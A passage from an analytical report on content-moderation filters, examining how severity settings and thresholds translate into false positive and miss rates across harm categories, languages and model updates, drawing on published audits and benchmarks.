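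The categories are hard to compare because precision falls as harmful items become rarer. In OpenAI's table, every narrower category has a lower figure than its broad counterpart. Most of the narrower categories are subsets by definition (threatening harassment is harassment that also includes violence or serious harm), so they must be rarer in the test data. Their figures would therefore tend to be lower even if the model detected them equally well.

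The gap between 0.950 and 0.637 may therefore be partly due to how common each harm was in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't report. The figures also date from September 2024, when OpenAI tested and released the model, although it published the document in June 2026.

False positive rates and miss rates don't have this problem, because testers calculate one only from harmless items and the other only from harmful ones. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, measured both for 19 filters at their default settings. They collected rules from more than 150 policy documents, including the content policies of YouTube and five other social media platforms. Language models with few safety restrictions then wrote items that broke each rule. For each of these, the researchers had a model write a harmless twin by changing as few words as possible to reverse the intent. These are the results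 for the Amazon and Microsoft filters on six of the 18 YouTube categories:

| YouTube category | Amazon: false positive rate | Amazon: miss rate | Microsoft: false positive rate | Microsoft: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 11.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 53.3% |
| Harassment | 14.1% | 48.9% | 3.0% | 81.4% |
| Violent and graphic content | 14.4% | 52.7% | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Sexual content | 12.3% | 50.6% | 5.6% | 69.6% |
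| Self-harm and suicide | 11.3% | 58.1% | 4.7% | 67.0% |
| Violent extremism | 6.2% | 83.1% | 6.1% | 74.9% |

Amazon's filter wrongly flagged the same share of harmless items for hate speech and self-harm, 11.3%, but missed 24% of the hate speech and 58% of the self-harm content. The filter was worse at recognizing self-harm. A badly placed threshold can't explain the difference, because moving a threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. Microsoft's filter was also worse at recognizing self-harm, and both its error rates were higher there than for hate speech.

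The absolute error rates are probably higher than most products would see. The harmless twins closely resemble harmful items, so the false positive rates should be higher than on ordinary traffic. The test applies YouTube's rules, so some of the misses are items that Amazon and Microsoft never meant their filters to catch. For example, Amazon's filter has no separate category for extremism, which may explain much of the 83%.

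Coverage matters even more outside social media. Amazon's filter caught 80% of the harmful items about cybersecurity, 53% of those about finance and 33% of those about law. Microsoft's filter caught less than 2% in each area. This is unsurprising, because none of its four severity categories deals with hacking, fraud or forged evidence, so its "high" setting has no meaning for these harms. *Safety-Flag* (2026) similarly found that ShieldGemma, a Google filter whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items, compared with 34.5% for Llama Guard 3.

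Filters with broad coverage also disagree on what to flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three of them on 257,210 sentences that had passed four simpler filters of the kind developers use to clean training data. The number each rated unsafe ranged from 3,921 to 10,800. Of Llama Guard's unsafe ratings, 69% were for intellectual property or privacy, which the simpler filters were not built to detect.

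Some of Kang and colleagues' results come from small samples. Their Spotify test seems to have had only 60 harmful and 60 harmless items on self-harm, since the rates move in steps of one sixtieth. Amazon's filter wrongly flagged 10 of the 60 harmless items, a false positive rate of 16.7%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%, so the result doesn't show that the filter treats self-harm differently on Spotify and YouTube. Two generations of OpenAI's filter have nearly identical false positive rates on four of the six platforms but different recall, which looks like a copying error. Two of the authors work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security products, but the company made none of the 19 filters tested.

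### The same threshold on different scores

A filter can separate harmful from harmless items equally well in two kinds of content and still have very different error rates on them. Hartmann and colleagues, who sent five million queries to five commercial services, found this in OpenAI's filter. They tested it on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements that often demean a group without using slurs, and on HateXplain, a set of short, usually more explicit posts written by people. The filter's area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, was 87.2% on ToxiGen and 87.3% on HateXplain. But it wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless items and missed 33.2% of hateful ones on ToxiGen, while on HateXplain it wrongly flagged 41.1% and missed 8.9%.

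The filter probably gives higher scores to all HateXplain posts, hateful or not, because they contain so many slurs and insults. A threshold that lets through most of the harmless ToxiGen statements then catches a large share of the harmless HateXplain posts.

The ToxiGen figures may contain an error. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit by the same group, gives OpenAI's filter a false positive rate of 33.2% and a miss rate of 56.0% on that dataset. Half of the items were hateful, so neither these rates nor those in the later paper fit the later paper's accuracy of 70.3%. A false positive rate of 3.3% and a miss rate of 56.0% would fit almost exactly, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, the contrast with HateXplain is even larger.

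The 2024 audit found the same shift in all four of the services it covered. Its other datasets included MegaSpeech, which also contains machine-written text:

| Filter | MegaSpeech: false positive rate | MegaSpeech: miss rate | HateXplain: false positive rate | HateXplain: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.4% | 43.9% | 46.3% | 20.0% |
| Google | 41.3% | 12.0% | 78.2% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.9% | 41.9% | 63.6% | 10.3% |
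| OpenAI | 8.4% | 37.3% | 45.4% | 8.9% |

Every filter had a higher false positive rate on HateXplain than on MegaSpeech, and a miss rate less than half as high. Lowering the threshold would also raise false positives and reduce misses, but the threshold was the same for both datasets. The datasets contain different kinds of hate speech rather than different categories of harm, but a filter's scores can shift in the same way between categories such as violence and self-harm.

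These numbers are out of date because the services have changed since 2024. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) draws lessons from the end of one of the five services in the larger audit. Newer independent tests of commercial filters are hard to find. *SITO* (2026), a company-commissioned audit of a filter called Tuteliq, describes such evidence as scarce, especially for filters aimed at fraud and child safety. *SITO* also reports that, according to Tuteliq's own documentation, nobody has measured the filter's false positive rate on harmless text.

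### Differences within one category

Even within hate speech, a single threshold can be strict for some groups and lenient for others. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". They used about 25,700 pairs built from templates and 9,200 adapted from HateXplain. On average, the word "gay" raised a sentence's score by 0.24 compared with "straight". At a threshold of 0.7, a harmless sentence about straight people that scored 0.5 would pass, but the same sentence about gay people would score about 0.74 and be blocked.

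The effect was smaller for most other groups and sometimes reversed. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, while "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. Services that give lower scores to harmless sentences about a group may also give lower scores to hateful ones. The services often missed hate speech against Asian and Latino people, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of such examples in the training data.

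The most extreme result came from Google's Natural Language API, which flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the filter wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless statements. An operator could not have predicted this from the filter's overall false positive rate on ToxiGen, which was 39%.

OpenAI's filter showed the least bias in the sentence-pair test, possibly because of how the company trained it. OpenAI says it added artificial sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" to the training data, with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket as the subject, to teach the model that the insult matters and not just the word "black". In an earlier version, 69,000 such examples raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

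Filters also block people who are arguing against hate. Hartmann and colleagues hand-sorted 928 harmless texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had wrongly flagged (false positives). Counter-speech, or replies that challenge a hateful statement and often quote it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27%, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up as much as 10%.

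These are shares of the errors, not error rates. Suppose a service wrongly flagged 1,000 comments, and 90 of them were counter-speech. Its false positive rate on counter-speech would be 90% if the test contained 100 counter-speech comments and 9% if it contained 1,000. The audit doesn't report how many it contained. The researchers also judged that between 2% and 13% of each service's supposed false positives were hateful after all, so the actual false positive rates are probably somewhat lower than reported.

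### Should every category have the same error rates?

Equal error rates in every category would be a poor goal because the harms differ in severity. Failing to block instructions for suicide is much worse than failing to block an insult, so a good filter should accept more harmless messages blocked by mistake in order to catch the instructions.

A label could still be comparable across categories without equal error rates. "Medium" could mean that the filter weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a wrong block in the same way in every category. The error rates would then differ, but for a reason the provider could state and an operator could check. Microsoft's definitions instead describe types of content, and don't mention how often the filter misclassifies that content or how much each mistake matters.

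The measured differences don't look deliberate either. If Amazon had wanted its filter to be especially careful about self-harm, the filter should have missed less self-harm than hate speech, in exchange for wrongly flagging more harmless items. In the YouTube test, it wrongly flagged the same share of harmless items for both categories and missed more than twice as much of the self-harm content as of the hate speech.

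The objection is a good argument for letting operators choose a different setting for each category, which the main providers already do. The operator of the homework tutor might want a strict self-harm setting for the model's replies and a lenient one for the children's messages, so that a child who asks for help gets an answer. But to choose well, the operator needs to know what each setting does in each category. If it wanted Amazon's filter to miss a smaller share of self-harm content than of hate speech, it might set self-harm one step stricter. With both at the same setting, the filter misses 58% of self-harm content and 24% of hate speech, so one step might not be enough, and the operator couldn't tell that from the labels.

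## Does "high" mean the same in every language?

None of the settings described so far changes with the language a user writes in. If the homework tutor has pupils in Lisbon and Paris, the operator picks one strength for hate speech, and the filter applies the same threshold to Portuguese and French. The setting has the same effect in both languages only if the filter gives a message and its translation similar scores, and separates harmful messages from harmless ones about equally well in each language.

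*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that neither condition held. All three authors have a stake in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, whose filter *SITO* audits. Harding is the company's chief scientific officer, and Kingston advises it. Tuteliq sells systems meant to recognize harmful behavior, and the paper argues that existing filters rely too heavily on wording. But the tests use public data and openly available models, and none of the five systems is Tuteliq's.

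### Harmless look-alikes and hate without slurs

The test sentences come from HateCheck, a public English test suite, and its multilingual extension, for which native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences. Sabadin and colleagues used two kinds of sentence in each language. About 900 are harmless but resemble hate speech because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it, say the opposite of something hateful, or swear without attacking a group. About 140 are hateful but contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. A filter that relies on vocabulary will tend to get both kinds wrong, so the error rates are much higher than on ordinary messages, and the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

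The simplest of the five systems is a list of offensive words, mostly translated from an Italian one. The second is a toxicity classifier that flags anything scoring 0.5 or more. The other three are language models trained as safety filters: a small and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, whose seventeen training languages include all eleven in the test. PolyGuard is unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark in the previous section. These three filters were built to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so a test on hate speech alone is somewhat outside their purpose.

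These are the results for the toxicity classifier and PolyGuard in seven of the languages (an AUC of 0.5 is chance):

| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed | Classifier: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% | 0.53 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 |
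| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% | 0.62 | 63.6% | 3.6% | 0.82 |
| Mandarin | 61.8% | 18.6% | 0.62 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 |
| Polish | 40.7% | 45.7% | 0.59 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% | 0.56 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% | 18.6% | 0.64 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 |

### One threshold, different errors

The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it wrongly flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese. Without anyone choosing it, Portuguese speakers would lose more of their harmless messages and French speakers would get less protection from hate.

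The two typical scores make the difference look larger than it is. Of the harmless French sentences, 42% scored at least 0.5. If the typical scores are medians, half of those sentences also scored 0.03 or less, so the classifier must give many sentences scores near 0 or near 1. When scores cluster at the extremes, a modest change in the share of high scores can move the median most of the way across the scale.

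Across all eleven languages, the classifier's two error rates had a rank correlation of −0.73, so languages with fewer wrong flags tended to have more missed hate. A fixed threshold would tend to produce this pattern if scores are higher in some languages than in others. At a threshold of 0.7, the correlation was stronger, at −0.88.

The word list had a correlation of −0.91 for a different reason: it contains more words in some languages than in others. In English, where it has many, it flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged 4% of the harmless sentences and missed all of the hateful ones. It flagged nothing in Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and the test sentences use the Latin alphabet, which many people use to write Hindi online.

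All three language models flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but they also missed the most hate there. The word list also had its fewest false positives in Hindi, so an operator who looked only at false positives would conclude that all four treat Hindi speakers best.

### What a separate threshold can repair

Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct for scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't make a filter better at distinguishing hate speech from text that only resembles it.

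In English, PolyGuard missed fewer than 1% of the hateful sentences but flagged 61% of the harmless look-alikes, so its threshold is very low for this material. A higher threshold would help, because PolyGuard usually scores hateful sentences above the look-alikes (its AUC is 0.87). If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, some threshold would bring both error rates to about 21%.

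By the same calculation, PolyGuard's equal error rate is at best about 44% in Arabic and 47% in romanized Hindi, compared with 50% for flagging sentences at random. The sentences are clear enough for people to classify much more accurately. Individual native speakers who labeled the same material got an average of 86% right across the two kinds of sentence in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

The classifier is close to random in French as well. If it flagged sentences at random, the share of hate it missed and the share of harmless sentences it flagged would add up to 100% at any setting. In French, they add up to 96%. If an operator lowered the French threshold until the filter missed only a quarter of the hate, as it does in Portuguese, the filter would probably flag around 70% of the harmless sentences.

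Larger models don't necessarily help the languages that need it most. The average AUC over nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one, but in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanized Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The large model flagged fewer harmless Arabic sentences than the small one (29% compared with 43%) but missed more of the hate (63% compared with 50%). Raising the small model's threshold would have had roughly the same effect.

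### Choosing the thresholds

An operator could still define "high" as the same false positive rate in every language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on a translation system for 1,600 languages, describes a similar method for a classifier that checks whether a translation has added toxicity. The developers set a threshold for each language pair so that the classifier would flag about 5% of harmless sentences, and used one global threshold for pairs without test sentences. Setting thresholds this way requires only harmless text, which is much easier to collect in dozens of languages than harmful text.

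But equal false positive rates don't give users equal protection. Under the bell-curve assumption, if PolyGuard flagged 5% of the harmless look-alikes in each language, it would miss about 52% of the hate in English, 91% in Arabic and 93% in romanized Hindi. If an operator equalized the miss rates instead, the false positive rates would become unequal. Only a filter that distinguishes hate from harmless look-alikes equally well in every language can equalize both.

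Setting thresholds also requires labeled examples. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how many are needed, using 25 models that answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether a request is harmful, and give each option a probability. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of the answers it was confident enough to give in English were correct. With the same thresholds, only 90% of the answers given in Tamil were correct. When they set thresholds separately for each language, accuracy on new items was 93.7% with 50 labeled examples per language, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

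Most companies can afford a few hundred examples per language. The larger problem was that the models answered fewer questions. At 95% accuracy, their confidence was high enough to answer 85% of the questions in English but only 60% in Tamil. If a filter sent its uncertain cases to human moderators, moderators who read Tamil would have to review 40% of the Tamil messages.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found the same pattern in three commercial services across 51 languages. The services sorted requests to a voice assistant, a task unrelated to safety. With each language's threshold fitted to a 5% error rate, the services could still handle 17 to 19 percentage points more of the requests in English than in the average other language. About half of the fitted thresholds produced error rates above 5% on new requests, even though each was based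 on about 500 labeled examples.

Translating every request into English first cut English's lead from 9–12 points to about 1 point, at a single fixed threshold of 0.9 and on requests the services understood in both languages. Translation might work less well for a safety filter. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Localization* that most standard translation models either tone down toxic content or mistranslate local slang, so an insult could reach the filter as something milder.

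An operator who sets a separate threshold for each language also needs to know which language a message is in. That is easy for a paragraph of Portuguese and harder for Singlish, the Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. If a message switches languages halfway through, it is not obvious which threshold applies.

### How large a gap does chance produce?

An operator that compares a filter's error rates across languages will find a best and a worst language even if the filter serves them all equally well. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and the operator tests 100 cases in each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten measurements are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the operator should expect a gap of about 9 points from chance alone.

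Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues gave the same figure. The expected gap, in percentage points, shrinks slowly as testers add cases and grows as they add languages:

| Cases per language | 5 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The problem gets worse as the error rate rises toward 50%. If the true error rate were 40% in all ten languages, testing 100 cases in each would still produce a gap of about 15 points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

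A tester needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have a rate of 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Comparing more languages barely changes these numbers. They apply separately to harmless and harmful cases and to each category of harm, so the total grows quickly.

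The bootstrap is a common way to put a margin of error on such a gap. It repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the gap each time, but it fails here. In the simulations, intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time never did when that gap was zero, because the best and worst measured rates always differ a little. When the true gap was 10 points, they contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

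Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times instead. A tester can then compare the real gap with the shuffled gaps, which are what to expect if language made no difference. Each language's 140 or so hateful sentences come from only about 20 templates, and a filter that misses one sentence from a template will probably miss the others, so the shuffling has to keep sentences from the same template together. This dependence between sentences made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been for independent sentences.

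By this test, chance alone doesn't explain the differences in missed hate. Even without Hindi, the gap for the large Qwen3Guard was 55 points, compared with 20 expected by chance. For PolyGuard, it was 15 points, compared with 8.

The test also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that PolyGuard silences Arabic speakers most and protects them less than speakers of any other language except romanized Hindi. PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language. But its gap in wrong flags between the best- and worst-served languages was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce 12.6. The evidence that it silences Arabic speakers more is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that it protects them less.

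### Commercial filters outside English

The five systems are all open models or word lists, and most operators buy a filter from a large provider. Chua and colleagues, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, tested five commercial filters at their default settings on 1,341 items in Singlish and translations of the same items into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores for two of the filters:

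| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

Amazon's filter had an F1 of 0.6 in Chinese and Tamil, which means it caught only about 3 in every 1,000 harmful items. Google's Model Armor scored an average of 69.5 over the four languages, Microsoft's filter 66.2 and OpenAI's 51.1.

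F1 is a poor guide to how well the better filters did. About 77% of the items were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 86.8, higher than any of the 13 commercial and open filters did in any language. The researchers also generated some of the items by searching for ones that fooled existing filters, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's, which put those three at a disadvantage.

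The filters also flagged harmless language. In Singlish, people say they will "jump down MRT track" (in front of a train) to express frustration, and most of the filters flagged the phrase as serious self-harm. An operator in Singapore who chose a strict self-harm setting would block this common complaint.

Amazon's scores were very low because its filter covered only English, French and Spanish, according to the May 2025 AWS documentation the researchers used. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier with support for up to 60 languages, so the results don't describe that tier. They do show that a strength setting has almost no effect in a language the filter doesn't cover.

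A filter can work as well in another language as it does in English. In the *SITO* audit, Tuteliq's filter caught 89% of harmful messages in English, 93% in Ukrainian and 98% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless Ukrainian messages and 1.3% of the English ones, but all seven of the Ukrainian messages it wrongly flagged were written to closely resemble harmful ones. The filter did equally well on English messages and their Ukrainian translations. Language models wrote all the messages, so the results may not hold for real ones.

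Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, also found exceptions, but the "guardrails" they studied are refusals that developers train into chatbots, not filters with a threshold an operator can set. The Stanford researchers sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to chatbots from five companies and collected 1.9 million responses. Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 gave the most unsafe answers in English. This evidence is less varied than it sounds, because each chatbot appears at up to four settings for randomness and 16 of the 22 configurations were versions of Grok. Still, it shows that English isn't always the safest language, so an operator can't assume which way a difference between languages will go.

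### Which languages do providers test?

Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many others, but warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary and tells operators to run their own tests. The request for IT news that the filter blocked as high-severity violence was in Korean, which is not one of the eight, but a single case can't show that the language was the cause.

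An older Microsoft post describes broader training, in more than 100 languages, but says the company designed the filter to support the same eight. It also presents as an advantage that customers don't need to specify a text's language. This convenience also makes it easy for an operator to apply one threshold to Arabic and English without considering whether it fits both.

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and simplified Chinese, for which AWS has tuned and tested the Standard tier's content filters. It lists more than 60 others, including Tamil and Malay, for which AWS has tested the filters but not tuned them. The older Classic tier covers only three languages. According to HKU SPACE's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), a copy of AWS's launch announcement, Classic was the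 default, so an operator with Tamil-speaking users had to know to switch to Standard.

AWS warns that its filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." It supports Hindi in the Latin alphabet for blocking topics an operator has banned, but not for detecting hate or violence. An operator in India might see "Hindi" on the list of supported languages and assume that it includes the Latin-alphabet Hindi many of its users type.

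In these documents, neither company gives an error rate for any language, so "tested" could mean that the filter did well or only that someone checked it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends that providers validate and report performance separately for every language they support. Some developers already do this. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) breaks down its results by language so that readers can check whether the averages hide uneven coverage.

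Even a published figure depends on where the test sentences came from. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports testing another filter in eight languages with machine-translated English test sets, because its developers found few good multilingual ones. Du and colleagues tested models on two general language tests, each translated both by people and by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, the 25 models scored 15.3 points lower than in English when people had translated it, and 6.2 points lower when a language model had.

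## Does a setting keep its meaning when the model is updated?

When an operator tests a setting in every category and language it needs, the results apply only to the version of the filter it tested. Providers retrain their classifiers to fix mistakes and keep up with new kinds of abuse. The old setting then applies to scores from a different model, so the error rates can change even though the operator has changed nothing.

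### A better filter that misses more

Take the product with a million messages again, 5,000 of them harmful. Suppose its filter is set to "medium", which the provider translates into a threshold of 0.70. The provider then releases a new classifier that is better at separating harmful messages from harmless ones but gives most messages lower scores. With invented but plausible numbers, these are the results at the old threshold and at two alternatives:

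| | Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.70 | 1% | 20% | 9,950 | 1,000 |
| New, same threshold | 0.70 | 0.2% | 27% | 1,990 | 1,350 |
| New, same false positive rate | 0.45 | 1% | 12% | 9,950 | 600 |
| New, same miss rate | 0.60 | 0.4% | 20% | 3,980 | 1,000 |

If the provider keeps the threshold at 0.70, the filter will let through 350 more harmful messages. The people who sent them have no reason to report this, and the operator will get far fewer complaints about wrong blocks, so the operator may think the update only improved the filter.

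The provider can adjust only one threshold, so it can generally hold only one of these quantities constant. With a threshold between 0.45 and 0.60, both error rates would be lower than before, and the provider would have to choose how much to reduce each. The children's tutor would probably want a threshold near 0.45, and the crime-fiction tool one near 0.60. If the provider picks one new threshold for every customer on "medium", it makes that choice for both of them.

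A provider could instead keep the written definition of each severity level constant. Microsoft could promise, for example, that violent scenes in fiction will count as low severity under every future model. It would then set the new classifier's cut-offs where the ratings best matched the definitions, which would determine both error rates. Moving a cut-off to restore the old false positive rate would put some content in the wrong severity level under the published definitions.

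Error rates are also comparable only while the definition of each severity level stays the same. If Microsoft moved neutral references to the Holocaust from medium to low, blocking them at the Medium setting would become an error, though it was correct before.

### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw's Perspective API scores for the same text have changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, which other researchers had split into openings and continuations and scored with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings in February 2023, the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives it as 49%).

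About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. If Jigsaw had only lowered all the scores, none would have risen above the threshold, so the retrained model must also have ranked some openings differently.

The change was larger at higher thresholds. The collection originally had 25,000 full sentences in each quarter of the scale, but only 5,228 scored 0.75 or more on the second run. An operator that blocked at 0.75 would have blocked about a fifth as many of these sentences as before, and one that blocked at 0.5 would have blocked about half as many.

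The way the collection was built probably exaggerates the drop. Its creators chose sentences by their old scores, so the high-scoring ones would include many that the old model had overrated. A new model with different errors would give those lower scores even if it were no more lenient overall.

But scores also fell on text that nobody had selected this way. A research team had published a method for making language models less toxic and reported an average worst-case toxicity score of 33.2%. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the difference.

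Perspective's scores for threats shifted about twice as far as its scores for toxicity, so if an operator used one threshold for both, its meaning would have changed more for threats. Because the sentences had no human labels, the comparison can't show how much of the change came from fewer wrong flags and how much from more misses.

### Which filters can an operator freeze?

Google ties its Gemini filters to the model that writes the answers. The filters have no version numbers of their own, and Google doesn't update them for a model it has already released, but it may change them for a future one. A setting therefore keeps its meaning at least until the operator moves to a new model. If blocked replies double after the move, either the new model writes riskier replies or the new filter is stricter. The operator can tell which by running both filters on the same text.

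Google Cloud's separate filter, Model Armor, does have numbered versions. According to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, an operator can choose a number, such as v3, or an alias, such as "Stable" or "Latest". The provider can point an alias to a new version at any time, while a number or date should always refer to the same version. Operators that don't choose get Stable, and their products move to a new version automatically whenever Google promotes one.

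Choosing a version number, known as pinning, only delays the switch to a newer version. Google retires a version 90 days after replacing it as Stable. In most regions, v1 and v2 retire on December 17, 2026, and products still pinned to them will then get the Stable version.

Pinning a version number hasn't always kept the filter the same, either. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records that Google released v3 in May 2026 and in July upgraded its filter for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, while v3 was still the Latest version. Google warns that stability may vary under the Latest alias, but says a number such as v3 or v4 ensures "fixed, unchanged behavior". An operator that tested v3 in June and pinned it would have had a different filter by August. Google says the upgrade improved accuracy and reduced false positives, but gives no figures.

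Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) introduced a similar choice for operators, who can pin version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 of Oracle's filters or take the default. Oracle says 1.0.1 is more accurate at content moderation, but doesn't say whether it blocks more or less.

With OpenAI, whether a setting keeps its meaning depends on the model name the operator uses. OpenAI published its accuracy figures for a dated model, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, but the examples in its guide use the alias `omni-moderation-latest`. It plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that "custom policies that rely on category_scores may need recalibration over time." An operator that uses its own threshold with the alias should therefore expect the threshold's effect to change, and OpenAI leaves the recalibration to the operator.

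Operators that rely on OpenAI's own flags have even less information. A reply in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* notes that OpenAI doesn't publish the cut-offs at which the filter flags content. If a cut-off moved, an operator would see only that different items were being flagged.

In AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, by contrast, a "version" is a snapshot that an operator takes of its own guardrail so that it can switch between configurations. The snapshot preserves the operator's choices, such as High for hate and Low for insults, but doesn't guarantee that the classifier behind those settings stays the same.

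Amazon has improved its filters both by adding a new tier and by updating an existing one. It kept the Classic tier when it launched the Standard tier, so operators could decide when to switch. In November 2025, it extended the Standard tier's filters to harmful content inside computer code, including comments and variable names (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025). The announcement describes this coverage as part of the tier's filters, so a setting of High probably began to cover more material without any action by the operator.

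Microsoft's customers have reported changes in filtering that they couldn't explain. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, describes a prompt that asked a model to convert an incident report into structured data. In July 2025, the filter blocked it about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm, apparently because the report described injuries. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and settings. If the block rate had still been 60%, the chance of ten passes in a row would have been about 1 in 10,000, so ten runs could have shown that something had changed.

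A volunteer moderator told Donoher that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter and can adjust the classifiers without changing the API version. This unofficial account fits what Lee reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*. The filter had rated the Korean request for IT news as high-severity violence but later rated it low, although Lee's team had changed nothing. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. In their published reply, Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings but didn't explain the change.

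Both changes look like improvements, because an accident report and a question about the news are harmless. But a filter that had just become more lenient would also have let them through, and an operator can't tell the difference without testing harmful items too. Microsoft could version the filter, since it already numbers the models behind its language-analysis service and retires them under a stated policy.

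### When the score or the default changes

An update can also change what a score is supposed to measure. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on an education company's forum, quotes OpenAI's older documentation as saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then announced calibrated scores that more accurately represent the probability of a violation. An operator that had found by trial and error that a threshold of 0.7 worked well had no reason to expect it to work as well with the new scores.

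OpenAI also promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". This is compatible with its warning about recalibration, because two calibrated filters can still have different error rates at the same threshold. The weaker one will identify fewer of the harmful items with high confidence and give the rest lower scores, so it will usually miss more of them.

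Google changed the default for newer models. It lists OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later, but its instructions for direct web requests, on the same page, still label BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default. In November 2025, the guide for Google's developer service had a similar contradiction. Google wrote that the filter blocks content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe by default, but further down it listed the default for newer stable models as "Block none".

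An operator that had never chosen a level could therefore have lost its adjustable filters by upgrading the model. In the Google Cloud version, OFF also stops the filter from returning ratings, so the operator's logs would have no scores to show that harmful content was getting through. Operators can avoid the problem by explicitly setting a level for every category.

### Drift without an update

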